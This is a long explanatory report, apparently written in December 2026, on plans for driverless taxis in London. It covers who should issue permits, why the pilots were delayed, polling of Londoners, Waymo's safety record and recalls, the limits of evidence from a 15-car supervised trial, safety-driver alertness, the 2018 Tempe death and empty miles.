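According to Popa, no London operator had finished the first stage by early September. If that stage was the preliminary check of the company and its system, no operator had reached the full review by then. No company appears to have announced a permit for a driverless London service by early December.

The government's hope of bookings in 2026 now looks unrealistic. Even if the DVSA asked TfL for consent on Monday 7 December, TfL could take until 17 January to answer.

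Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame for the delay because it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. After two weeks of interviews with TfL insiders, companies and researchers, Kersley found that the causes were more complicated and included disputes inside TfL and the limits of the technology. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but in October it still had not said when the guidance would come, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

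Without the guidance, companies will find it harder to design a service that TfL will accept. But the Act does not require TfL to publish any, and the six weeks begin when the DVSA asks for consent, whether or not the guidance is ready. If no company had passed the first stage by September, TfL had probably not yet received a formal request that it could refuse.

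## Should the city or the government control robotaxis?

The government grants the permits for driverless services, and TfL can only consent or refuse. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee called for TfL to take over the permits, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also asking ministers for more power. The DfT prefers the current arrangement. The dispute makes little difference to the 15 supervised cars, which TfL licenses itself, but its outcome will determine who can limit driverless fleets of hundreds or thousands.

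### The Assembly's inquiry

In the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London*, the committee set out to examine how London could license robotaxis, what part the mayor and TfL should play, and whether the cars fit the Mayor's Transport Strategy. The strategy aims to cut traffic by 10% to 15% and have Londoners make 80% of their trips on foot, by cycle or by public transport. Any car service will struggle to show that it helps meet those targets, but the test is fair because the government's own guidance lets TfL consider local transport policy when deciding whether to consent.

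The committee held its first hearing on 9 June, with Thomas Ableman, a former TfL director of strategy and innovation, and three specialists in transport and technology policy. Later that month, it heard from disability, cycling and safety witnesses and then from Wayve, Freenow and other operators, in the session announced in the London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026). Two TfL directors gave evidence on 14 July. The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, told the London Assembly press office in August that it had also spoken to the taxi and minicab trades, the DfT, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo.

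Russell, a Green, was a critic before the inquiry began. In her September 2025 *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*, she told the government that her "overriding concern" was that supporting automated vehicles would lock in the priority of motor vehicles over other transport. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, also urged caution, saying on the day the report came out that London "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs", according to GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*.

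In its report, published on 12 October, the committee said it had not heard "sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). This leaves the companies room to make their case later.

The committee treated the current permit scheme as a temporary arrangement for small trials. EconoTimes reported that it wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set limits on fleets once the full Automated Vehicles Act takes effect. Until then, the committee wants TfL to use its consent to secure strict safety standards, shared data, records of how far the cars drive empty, and clear plans for disabled passengers and emergencies. TfL and ministers don't have to accept these recommendations.

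### The case for national permits

The DfT's main argument, which Connick attributes to the Law Commissions, is that the work needs expertise and common standards. A car that misjudges cyclists is dangerous in Leeds as well as in London, and it would be wasteful for every council to discover the fault separately.

That is a good reason for national government to judge the driving, but the committee's recommendation is about permits. The Vehicle Certification Agency could keep deciding whether a car drives safely while TfL issued the permit to run the service. For a permit, the DVSA examines such things as whether the company is trustworthy and how it would help a passenger who falls ill, and much of this resembles what TfL already considers when it licenses minicab operators. The ministry's argument is stronger for smaller councils that lack TfL's staff, and for companies that want to run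 the same service in several cities.

Local licensing has let minicabs licensed by other councils work in London under those councils' standards. Robotaxi permits should avoid this problem whoever issues them, because each permit is limited to named areas.

Business groups care more about speed and investment. In *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*, Richardson (2026) warned on behalf of BusinessLDN, a membership body for London businesses, that prolonged uncertainty or "fragmented decision-making" could send companies to other cities. The technology trade association techUK (2026) also urged approval and said several of its members were preparing to launch in London.

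Yet in the submission, Richardson asked for TfL to publish assessment criteria and likely decision times, collect data from the companies and keep firm control of empty driving, not for it to have a smaller role. These requests support a clear process more than a national one. Giving TfL the power to issue permits might even simplify the process, since a company now needs approval from both the DVSA and TfL.

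A better reason to keep the present arrangement is that it gives TfL only six weeks to answer a consent request. If TfL issued the permits with no deadline, it could stop a service by taking a long time to decide. Any proposal to transfer the power to TfL should therefore include a deadline.

### The case for city control

TfL licenses taxis and minicabs, manages London's main roads and oversees its buses, so it would have to deal with any congestion robotaxis caused. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, has said TfL will allow driverless cars only if they do not increase congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital's traffic*. Glenn Lyons, a professor of future mobility who gave evidence to the inquiry, worries that cities will end up asking how they can help robotaxis instead of how robotaxis can help them. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*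 (2026), Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic about the technology, also argues for more local democratic control.

A DfT spokesperson replied that London already has a veto, which Parliament scrutinised before passing the Act (Jaffer, *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged*). The companies take the veto seriously. In September, Waymo published a document saying it was ready to work with London "to earn its consent".

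But a veto is most useful before a service starts. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the committee that TfL could not put conditions on a permit and had "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". That is right, except that TfL still has a role when an operator asks to add cars. If an approved fleet kept blocking a bus lane, TfL could only complain to the DVSA.

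A company could promise during early talks to keep its cars off certain streets, but Wright notes that it is unclear how enforceable such promises would be. It would be safest for the DVSA to make them conditions of the permit, but the DVSA would then have to enforce them, and it might see a local traffic problem as less urgent than TfL would.

The government has recently chosen city control for another new form of transport. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which became law in April 2026, makes TfL the licensing authority for dockless hire bikes in Greater London, according to Browning (2026), in *TfL ‘in listening mode’ as London awaits e-bike licensing rules*. E-bikes raise similar questions about crowded streets and competing fleets, although they don't require an assessment of self-driving software. Transferring power to the city can also be slow. In October, TfL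 still could not use its new power because the DfT had not begun consulting on the rules.

City control of permits would leave a large gap because, according to Lord, companies could run automated vehicles for other purposes, such as delivering shopping and food, without TfL's approval. If driverless delivery vans became common, TfL could limit the robotaxis in a congested street but would have no equivalent power over the vans.

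On balance, the case for moving the permits to TfL is stronger than the DfT acknowledges, provided that national agencies still assess how the cars drive and TfL has to decide on time.

### Khan's request for a cap

Khan has moved from relying on the veto to asking for more powers. In December 2025, he said TfL's consent would depend on whether applications supported the transport strategy's objectives, as quoted in OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. On 1 November 2026, the Guardian reported that Khan was lobbying for more powers for TfL and had raised the possibility of a cap, citing congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and minicab drivers. EconoTimes, which relayed the story, noted that it gave no number for the cap and no timetable.

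Fleishman (2018), in *London Mayor Calls on U.K. Government for Right to Cap Uber*, reported that Khan had already asked the transport minister for a similar power to cap Uber and its rivals. Eight years later, TfL still cannot cap minicabs. Lord told the Assembly that London had about 130,000 and that the number was heading towards "unsustainable" levels.

Robotaxis would be easier to cap, because every permit already specifies its vehicles. TfL can refuse any one fleet it thinks is too big, but it has no power to set a total for the whole city. Suppose five companies each apply for 200 cars. Each fleet might look reasonable by itself, but TfL would have to justify refusing the fifth company after accepting the other four. A cap would let TfL plan for a total, such as 400 or 1,000 cars, and publish it in advance.

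A cap would also protect the businesses already in the market. Liam Griffin, chief executive of the minicab company Addison Lee, has called for a limit on permits "in the first instance" and a minimum fare to prevent predatory pricing, both of which would help his company. A cap could still be a good idea, but TfL would need to base the number on evidence about traffic rather than on how much competition existing firms want.

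### Why were there no driverless pilots in spring 2026?

The DfT announced in June 2025 that small driverless services would start in spring 2026. The Associated Press was still reporting that timetable in February 2026, in an article about a Wayve test run ahead of the trials (Chan, 2026). No such service started that spring.

The Financial Times' anonymous sources blamed the lack of guidance from TfL, which has been slow to produce it. Sources at TfL told Jaffer in July that guidance would come "shortly", but in October TfL was still drafting it and had given the London Assembly Transport Committee no date. The closest substitute is a set of five outcomes, published in 2025, that TfL wants self-driving services to support.

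However, the missing guidance cannot explain why the government missed the spring target, because the national timetable had made a spring launch practically impossible before TfL had anything to decide. The DfT published its own guidance for applicants only in April (Huseyin, 2026, *DfT sets out criteria for companies planning fully driverless pilots*), and nobody could apply for a permit before 15 May. Even if the DVSA had asked TfL for consent that same day, TfL could have taken until 25 June to answer. The agencies would also have needed time to examine the company and the cars.

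TfL's guidance could have mattered more over the summer and autumn. By mid-October, nearly five months after applications opened, none of the three prospective operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to the DVSA, according to Wright. TfL had therefore not vetoed or delayed any formal request. In July, the trade body techUK said it was looking forward to TfL's decisions on "the pilot applications before it", which seems to contradict this. It may have meant informal proposals, or the licences for Wayve's supervised cars, which TfL granted 12 days later.

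A company might not apply because it is waiting to learn what TfL wants, or because its technology isn't ready for the safety assessment. Outsiders can't tell which. Unready technology is a less convincing explanation for Waymo than for Wayve, because Waymo has thousands of driverless cars in America, but its software also has to work in London. If several companies apply within weeks of TfL publishing its guidance, that would suggest the lack of guidance was the main obstacle.

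Kersley blames both disputes inside TfL and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. There is some public evidence of confusion about TfL's role. Lord told the Assembly that driverless cars would have to meet private hire rules. The permit regulations were not ready at the time, but the 2024 Act already provided an exemption. Lord was right that TfL could block a service but apparently wrong about how. This shows that TfL's leadership had not settled how the new system would work, but it does not show that its staff were fighting each other.

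Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer. Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* reports that drivers in the App Drivers' and Couriers' Union asked him to pause the trials. Wright, citing the Financial Times, reports that Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace. That might cause further delays, but it came too late to explain the missed spring target.

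### What do Londoners think?

The committee commissioned YouGov to survey 1,053 adults in London between 12 and 19 June 2026. London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) reports that 42% opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in the city, 29% supported it and 29% did neither. The share who said they were likely to use the vehicles was also 29%. The most common worries were how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Only 17% trusted the companies much with personal data.

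YouGov weighted the answers to represent all London adults. If the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of that size, opponents probably outnumbered supporters by 8 to 18 percentage points. Opponents were still short of a majority.

Other surveys look more hostile because they were about trust. Richardson cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 79% of Britons had little or no trust in driverless taxis and 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver. In a survey by HPI, a car data company, 79% of Londoners would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one. HPI questioned just over 2,000 people across the UK, so its London figure is probably based on a few hundred. Together, these results suggest that many people who would not want to ride in a robotaxi do not mind others doing so.

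The June survey took place almost three months before the first public rides, so hardly any respondents had ridden in one of the cars. Richardson expects confidence to grow as people see well-run services, and asking the same questions again in 2027 could test that. The published results also don't cover who should issue permits. Wright thinks Londoners seem to support the committee's approach to regulation, but the survey is only evidence that more of them oppose the cars than support them. Someone who opposes robotaxis might be happy for either TfL or the DfT to refuse them.

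### The position in December 2026

TfL does not appear to have published its consent guidance by early December, and the government has not announced any transfer of permits to TfL. In its last clear statement, in June, the DfT said it had no plans to change the roles. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, may be more sympathetic to the committee's argument for devolution than Starmer was. But the 2024 Act gives the Secretary of State the power over taxi-like services in England, so a full transfer might need a new Act of Parliament. That would be hard to pass before the second half of 2027.

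On 3 December, the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to research how public transport could lead the use of self-driving technology (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). TfL could do this research without controlling the permits. Russell has pointed to Oslo, where the aim is for self-driving vehicles to take people from poorly served areas to trains and buses, and told PHTM that this could be a "huge opportunity" for outer London.

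## How safe are the cars, and what can a 15-car trial show?

Outsiders cannot yet tell how safe the London cars are, because Uber, Wayve and TfL do not appear to have published any crash or takeover figures for the service. The best evidence on robotaxis comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same American cities. But Waymo uses different software and sensors on different streets. A year of rides in 15 cars should show a good deal about how Wayve's software performs in London, but very little about how safe the cars would be with nobody at the wheel.

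### A careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that using them makes Britain's roads safer overall. The DfT published a draft in June 2026, in a consultation titled *Automated vehicles*.

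A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. Suppose 95 drivers in every 100 are alert and have one crash per million miles, while the other five are drunk or on their phones and have 21. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 25% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than the alert ones. The UK government therefore promises a higher standard than the average human driver in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

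The Law Commissions had also considered requiring self-driving cars to match a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or to do better than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low for machines that never get tired. In response to a later call for evidence, carmakers and technology companies said nobody had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure one.

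The draft has no numerical target. Its ten principles cover behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and staying within the conditions the system was designed for. One is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that halved injuries to people in cars but hit more cyclists would therefore fall short of that principle. The DVSA and VCA have already adapted the framework driving examiners use so they can assess how cars behave in driverless pilots.

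The DfT gives practical reasons for not setting a numerical safety target. Early fleets will be too small to prove that they have met one, police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics are available only after a car is on the road. These are good reasons, but without a target the government has to assume that cars which behave carefully in tests will also crash less, and only later crash data can check that assumption.

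The principles are intended for cars authorised under the full Act, so Wayve's supervised cars don't have to meet them.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page has the largest set of results, and the company updates it as it reports new crashes. It covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driving seat through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. It compares the total with police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

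On this comparison, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had three. Waymo had 0.67 crashes involving any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The table breaks down the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
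| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, probably because a car can drive well and still be hit from behind.

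Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have made the reduction look larger or smaller than it is. If the human figures are right, the usual statistical calculation puts the true reduction in serious crashes between 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes of any severity, so the range for those is narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

These results extend a series of peer-reviewed papers, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The newest covered 56.7 million miles, separated the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at junctions. Waymo conducted the research itself, but outsiders can check much of it because American companies must report their crashes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo publishes the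 data behind its calculations.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. This avoids disputes over mileage and includes other companies, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. The paper supports the finding that junction crashes fell by more than most other types.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare damage and injury claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Claims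 also reflect fault better than crash counts do, since a driver's insurer does not normally pay when someone else caused the crash. But Waymo supplied its own data, so this evidence is not fully independent.

### American recalls and investigations

A car can have few crashes and still break traffic rules. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic.

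Waymo filed two recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. The remedy for both is new software. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries, but it was still working on the fix.

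NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo's cars had driven past school buses in Atlanta and Austin that were stopped with their red lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Even so, a fault that continues after a fix is more worrying than a newly discovered one.

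Waymo's crash comparison would leave out nearly all of this, because it excludes freeways and doesn't count a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Britain has no identical school bus rule, but its draft principles would require cars to respect roadworks and diversions and to follow instructions from the emergency services. A robotaxi could therefore injure far fewer people than the average driver and still not meet those principles.

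### Is Waymo's comparison fair?

The London Assembly says critics make two main objections to claims that robotaxis are safer than human drivers: the comparisons are not like for like, and the cars have not driven far enough to support the claims.

Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. Waymo assumes they miss 32% of those that cause an injury, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower, which is still a large difference. The figures for serious injuries have no such adjustment, so they don't depend on this assumption.

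The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. The safety charity RoSPA warned the government that overall comparisons can hide differences in drivers' experience and impairment. In simulations, Waymo has compared its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and looking at the danger. It says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

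If half of all human injury crashes involved an impaired or distracted driver, removing those crashes would leave careful drivers with about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. This rough calculation favours the careful drivers, because it removes the other drivers' crashes but keeps their miles. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if more than four-fifths of human injury crashes were removed. So Waymo may well meet a standard close to Britain's on injuries, though its recalls are evidence that it does not on behaviour.

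Another objection is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty and never have a driver to injure. Waymo replies, convincingly, that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Its answer on time of day is weaker because its traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more night driving than other cars, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are.

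Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims in evidence to the London Assembly Transport Committee. The committee also heard that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres could put people at risk. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. But they leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerved round a stopped Waymo and was hit by a van, the crash would not count. The figures for human drivers leave out the same kind of crash, so the comparison is consistent, but it could miss some of the harm that hesitant cars cause.

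Critics have a stronger case when they say that Waymo has driven too few miles for anyone to judge its rate of fatal crashes. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have only three or four in the distance Waymo has covered. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it needs more miles. It includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but does not report them separately.

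In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but replaying past crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

### Would the results carry over to London?

Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate is 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles but 90% below it in San Francisco. Even if Waymo drove as well in London as in America, its percentage advantage would depend on how often Londoners crash. The draft British principles address this by requiring comparisons with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British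 drivers in similar places.

Waymo's cars also drive on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The committee was not convinced that the American results would apply to London's complicated road network.

The gap is wider still for Wayve, because its London cars apparently have no lidar and its software works without detailed maps. Waymo's record is good evidence that a driverless service can be much safer than ordinary driving, but it is not evidence that Wayve's would be.

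On 27 June 2026, a Waymo turning right out of a queue of traffic on London's Old Kent Road collided with an oncoming motorbike. Human drivers also crash while turning across traffic, and one collision cannot show whether Waymo's cars do so more often. Waymo's London cars also have specialists at the wheel, so the crash is evidence about the software only if the software was driving. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*, describes many people online treating a photograph of the scene as proof that the technology is dangerous.

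### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe?

If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, an equally safe robotaxi fleet would have a chance of *e*^(−*rm*) of driving *m* miles without causing one, where *e* is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. So about 3/*r* miles without a death are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than the human drivers.

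Great Britain has recently had about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 335 billion vehicle miles, according to DfT statistics. That is about 5 deaths per billion miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Assuming each of the 15 London cars drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 600,000 miles a year and take 1,000 years to reach that total.

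A year without a death would therefore be almost no evidence that the cars are safe, because fifteen average human drivers covering the same distance would have a 99.7% chance of the same result. If the fleet had one death, it would have to drive about 950 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Injuries are more common, so they need fewer miles. How many depends heavily on which human drivers the cars have to beat.

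| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed with none | Time for 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Great Britain | 5 per billion miles | 600 million | 1,000 years |
| Reported injuries, Great Britain | About 390 per billion miles | 7.7 million | 13 years |
| Injury crashes, Waymo's American benchmark | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 16 months |

The last two rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The British rate counts injured people, leaves out injuries the police never heard about and includes motorways, which are relatively safe. Waymo's rate counts vehicles involved in injury crashes, adjusts for unreported crashes and covers busy American cities. A fair London benchmark would probably fall between them, so the 15 cars might need several years without an injury crash.

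A year with 15 cars probably wouldn't be enough to show that Wayve's cars are safer than human drivers, even if the software were very good. In 0.8 million miles, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 41% chance of at least one injury crash, often because someone else drove into it, and would then need more miles to demonstrate its safety. At the national rate, 15 average human drivers would have about a 79% chance of getting through the year without an injury, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the Wayve cars were any safer.

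The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Wayve updates it monthly, so a year of rides might include a dozen versions, each driven only about 50,000 miles. Combining their results is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but an update can make the software worse in some situations.

### What can 15 cars measure?

The trial can measure events that are much more common than crashes. If safety drivers took over once every 100 miles, for example, the fleet would have about 6,000 takeovers in a year, enough to measure the rate to within about 3%. Wayve could compare the rates on wet and dry days, or check whether a new version of the software leads to fewer takeovers at roundabouts.

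A count of takeovers can still mislead. Nervous drivers might take over more often than relaxed ones, for example whenever a bus comes close. The rate would also fall if Uber stopped sending the cars down difficult streets. And some takeovers matter far more than others: ten to avoid a pedestrian are more important than 1,000 to get round a parked lorry. Knowing why each takeover happened and what the car would have done otherwise would be more useful. Wayve can estimate what the car would have done by replaying the scene in its simulator.

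Near misses are also useful evidence, because the cars' sensors can record how close each car came to other road users and how hard it had to brake. A cyclist who passed within half a metre would appear in these records even if nobody was hurt. To compare the cars fairly with human-driven ones on the same streets, the companies would have to define a near miss in advance and use the same definition for both.

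Passengers can report problems that the sensors miss, such as a car seeming about to pull out in front of a van. But a ride can feel smooth without being safe, and people who chose to join Uber's interest list may be more forgiving than other Londoners. Pedestrians and cyclists can't rate the cars through Uber's app, so TfL would need another way to collect their complaints.

None of these measures can settle how safe the cars would be without a driver. If safety drivers prevented six injury crashes over 600,000 miles and no others happened, the public record would show no injury crashes. Without anyone to take over, the same software would have had all six, a rate of ten per million miles, far more than the 3.77 in Waymo's human benchmark.

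The crash record of a supervised fleet therefore reflects both the software and the driver, so crash researchers treat supervised and driverless cars separately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a 2024 comparison in San Francisco with separate groups for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless cars from Cruise, another American company.

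Supervised miles are still useful because they show Wayve what its software gets wrong, and each takeover gives a warning without a crash. Siddartha Khastgir said in the University of Warwick statement that they should also show more clearly how automated driving copes with London's pedestrians and cyclists. But to use these miles as evidence for removing the driver, Wayve would have to show convincingly what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

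### Can a safety driver stay alert?

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within half an hour.

Reliable automation can make this worse, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (1993). In a simplified flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task, which is a reason to keep a safety driver free of other duties. In London, the driver may also have to help or talk to passengers.

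Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Reminders to pay attention had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent these crashes.

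Trained safety drivers should do better than people on a first half-hour outing, though they also spend far longer in the car. Inattention could become a bigger problem as Wayve's software improves, because a driver who takes over once a week instead of every five minutes may stop expecting anything to go wrong. Even a good supervised fleet can therefore go through a period when drivers take over too rarely to stay alert but the software still needs them.

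### The 2018 death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The car, a modified Volvo, had no passengers, and its safety driver had stopped watching the road. Uber was developing its own driving software at the time.

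In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

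The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited a second before slowing the car. Uber had added that delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to respond to real dangers. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and not doing enough to stop them becoming complacent. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight and found that Herzberg's decision to cross where she did had contributed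 to the crash.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, monitored the drivers with cameras, removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By then Uber no longer made driving software, having sold its self-driving unit to a company called Aurora at the end of 2020.

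The crash is weak evidence about Wayve's software, which is newer and works differently, but it is much more relevant to how the London service supervises its drivers. Each Wayve car has one safety driver, as Uber's did in Tempe. Britain's code bans phone use, but the Tempe driver was not allowed to use one either. Useful protections would include limits on how long a driver can supervise without a break, and a camera that warns drivers when they look away. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have published their rules on either.

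### Who has to publish safety data?

Companies testing or running automated cars in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, including many minor ones. London has no comparable public record. The driver of a Wayve car must report an injury crash to the police in the usual way, and minicab owners have to tell TfL within 72 hours about accidents that materially affect a car's safety or appearance. The public would not learn from either kind of report how far the software had driven or how often someone had to take over.

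Most of the new British reporting duties don't apply to the supervised cars. Operators in the driverless pilots must report collisions to the VCA, and permit holders must publish reports on passenger safety. Under section 38 of the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State must also publish a yearly assessment of how well self-driving cars perform. The assessment will cover only cars authorised under the full Act, so the first one is unlikely before 2028.

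TfL could ask Uber and Wayve now for the data that the Transport Committee wants driverless services to share. Public pressure may help. In *Waymo's 2026 launch is making headlines*, published by the innovation consultancy DG Cities, its research director Ed Houghton says that people expect operators to be open about safety, particularly when things go wrong.

Even the American rules have not satisfied officials in San Francisco. After more than 1,500 Waymos stalled in a power cut in December 2025, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority kept pressing state and federal regulators to make companies report more data and to base permits on how well the cars perform. A useful start for London would be a quarterly table of the miles driven by the software, the number of crashes and near misses, and how often and why safety drivers took over.

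## What could robotaxis do to streets and passengers?

Fifteen supervised cars are too few to change London's traffic, and each has a driver who can help a passenger get in or move the car out of an ambulance's way. A driverless fleet of thousands could make congestion worse and would have no staff on board to do either job. Most of the evidence on large fleets comes from California, where Waymo's cars drive almost half their miles empty and where hundreds of them stopped in the street during a power cut.

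### Empty miles

A robotaxi takes up road space without carrying passengers while it drives around waiting for a booking and on its way to the pick-up.

In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) used Waymo's reports to California's Public Utilities Commission to study 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of that distance. The share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then stopped rising. As the fleet grew, cars drove shorter distances to each pick-up, but the distance they drove while waiting for bookings showed no clear trend.

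Suppose passengers want to travel a total of 1,000 miles, one booking at a time. If the cars drive 44% of their miles empty, they must cover 1,000 ÷ 0.56, or about 1,790 miles. At 33%, they would cover about 1,490. The extra empty miles add about 20% to the traffic for the same journeys.

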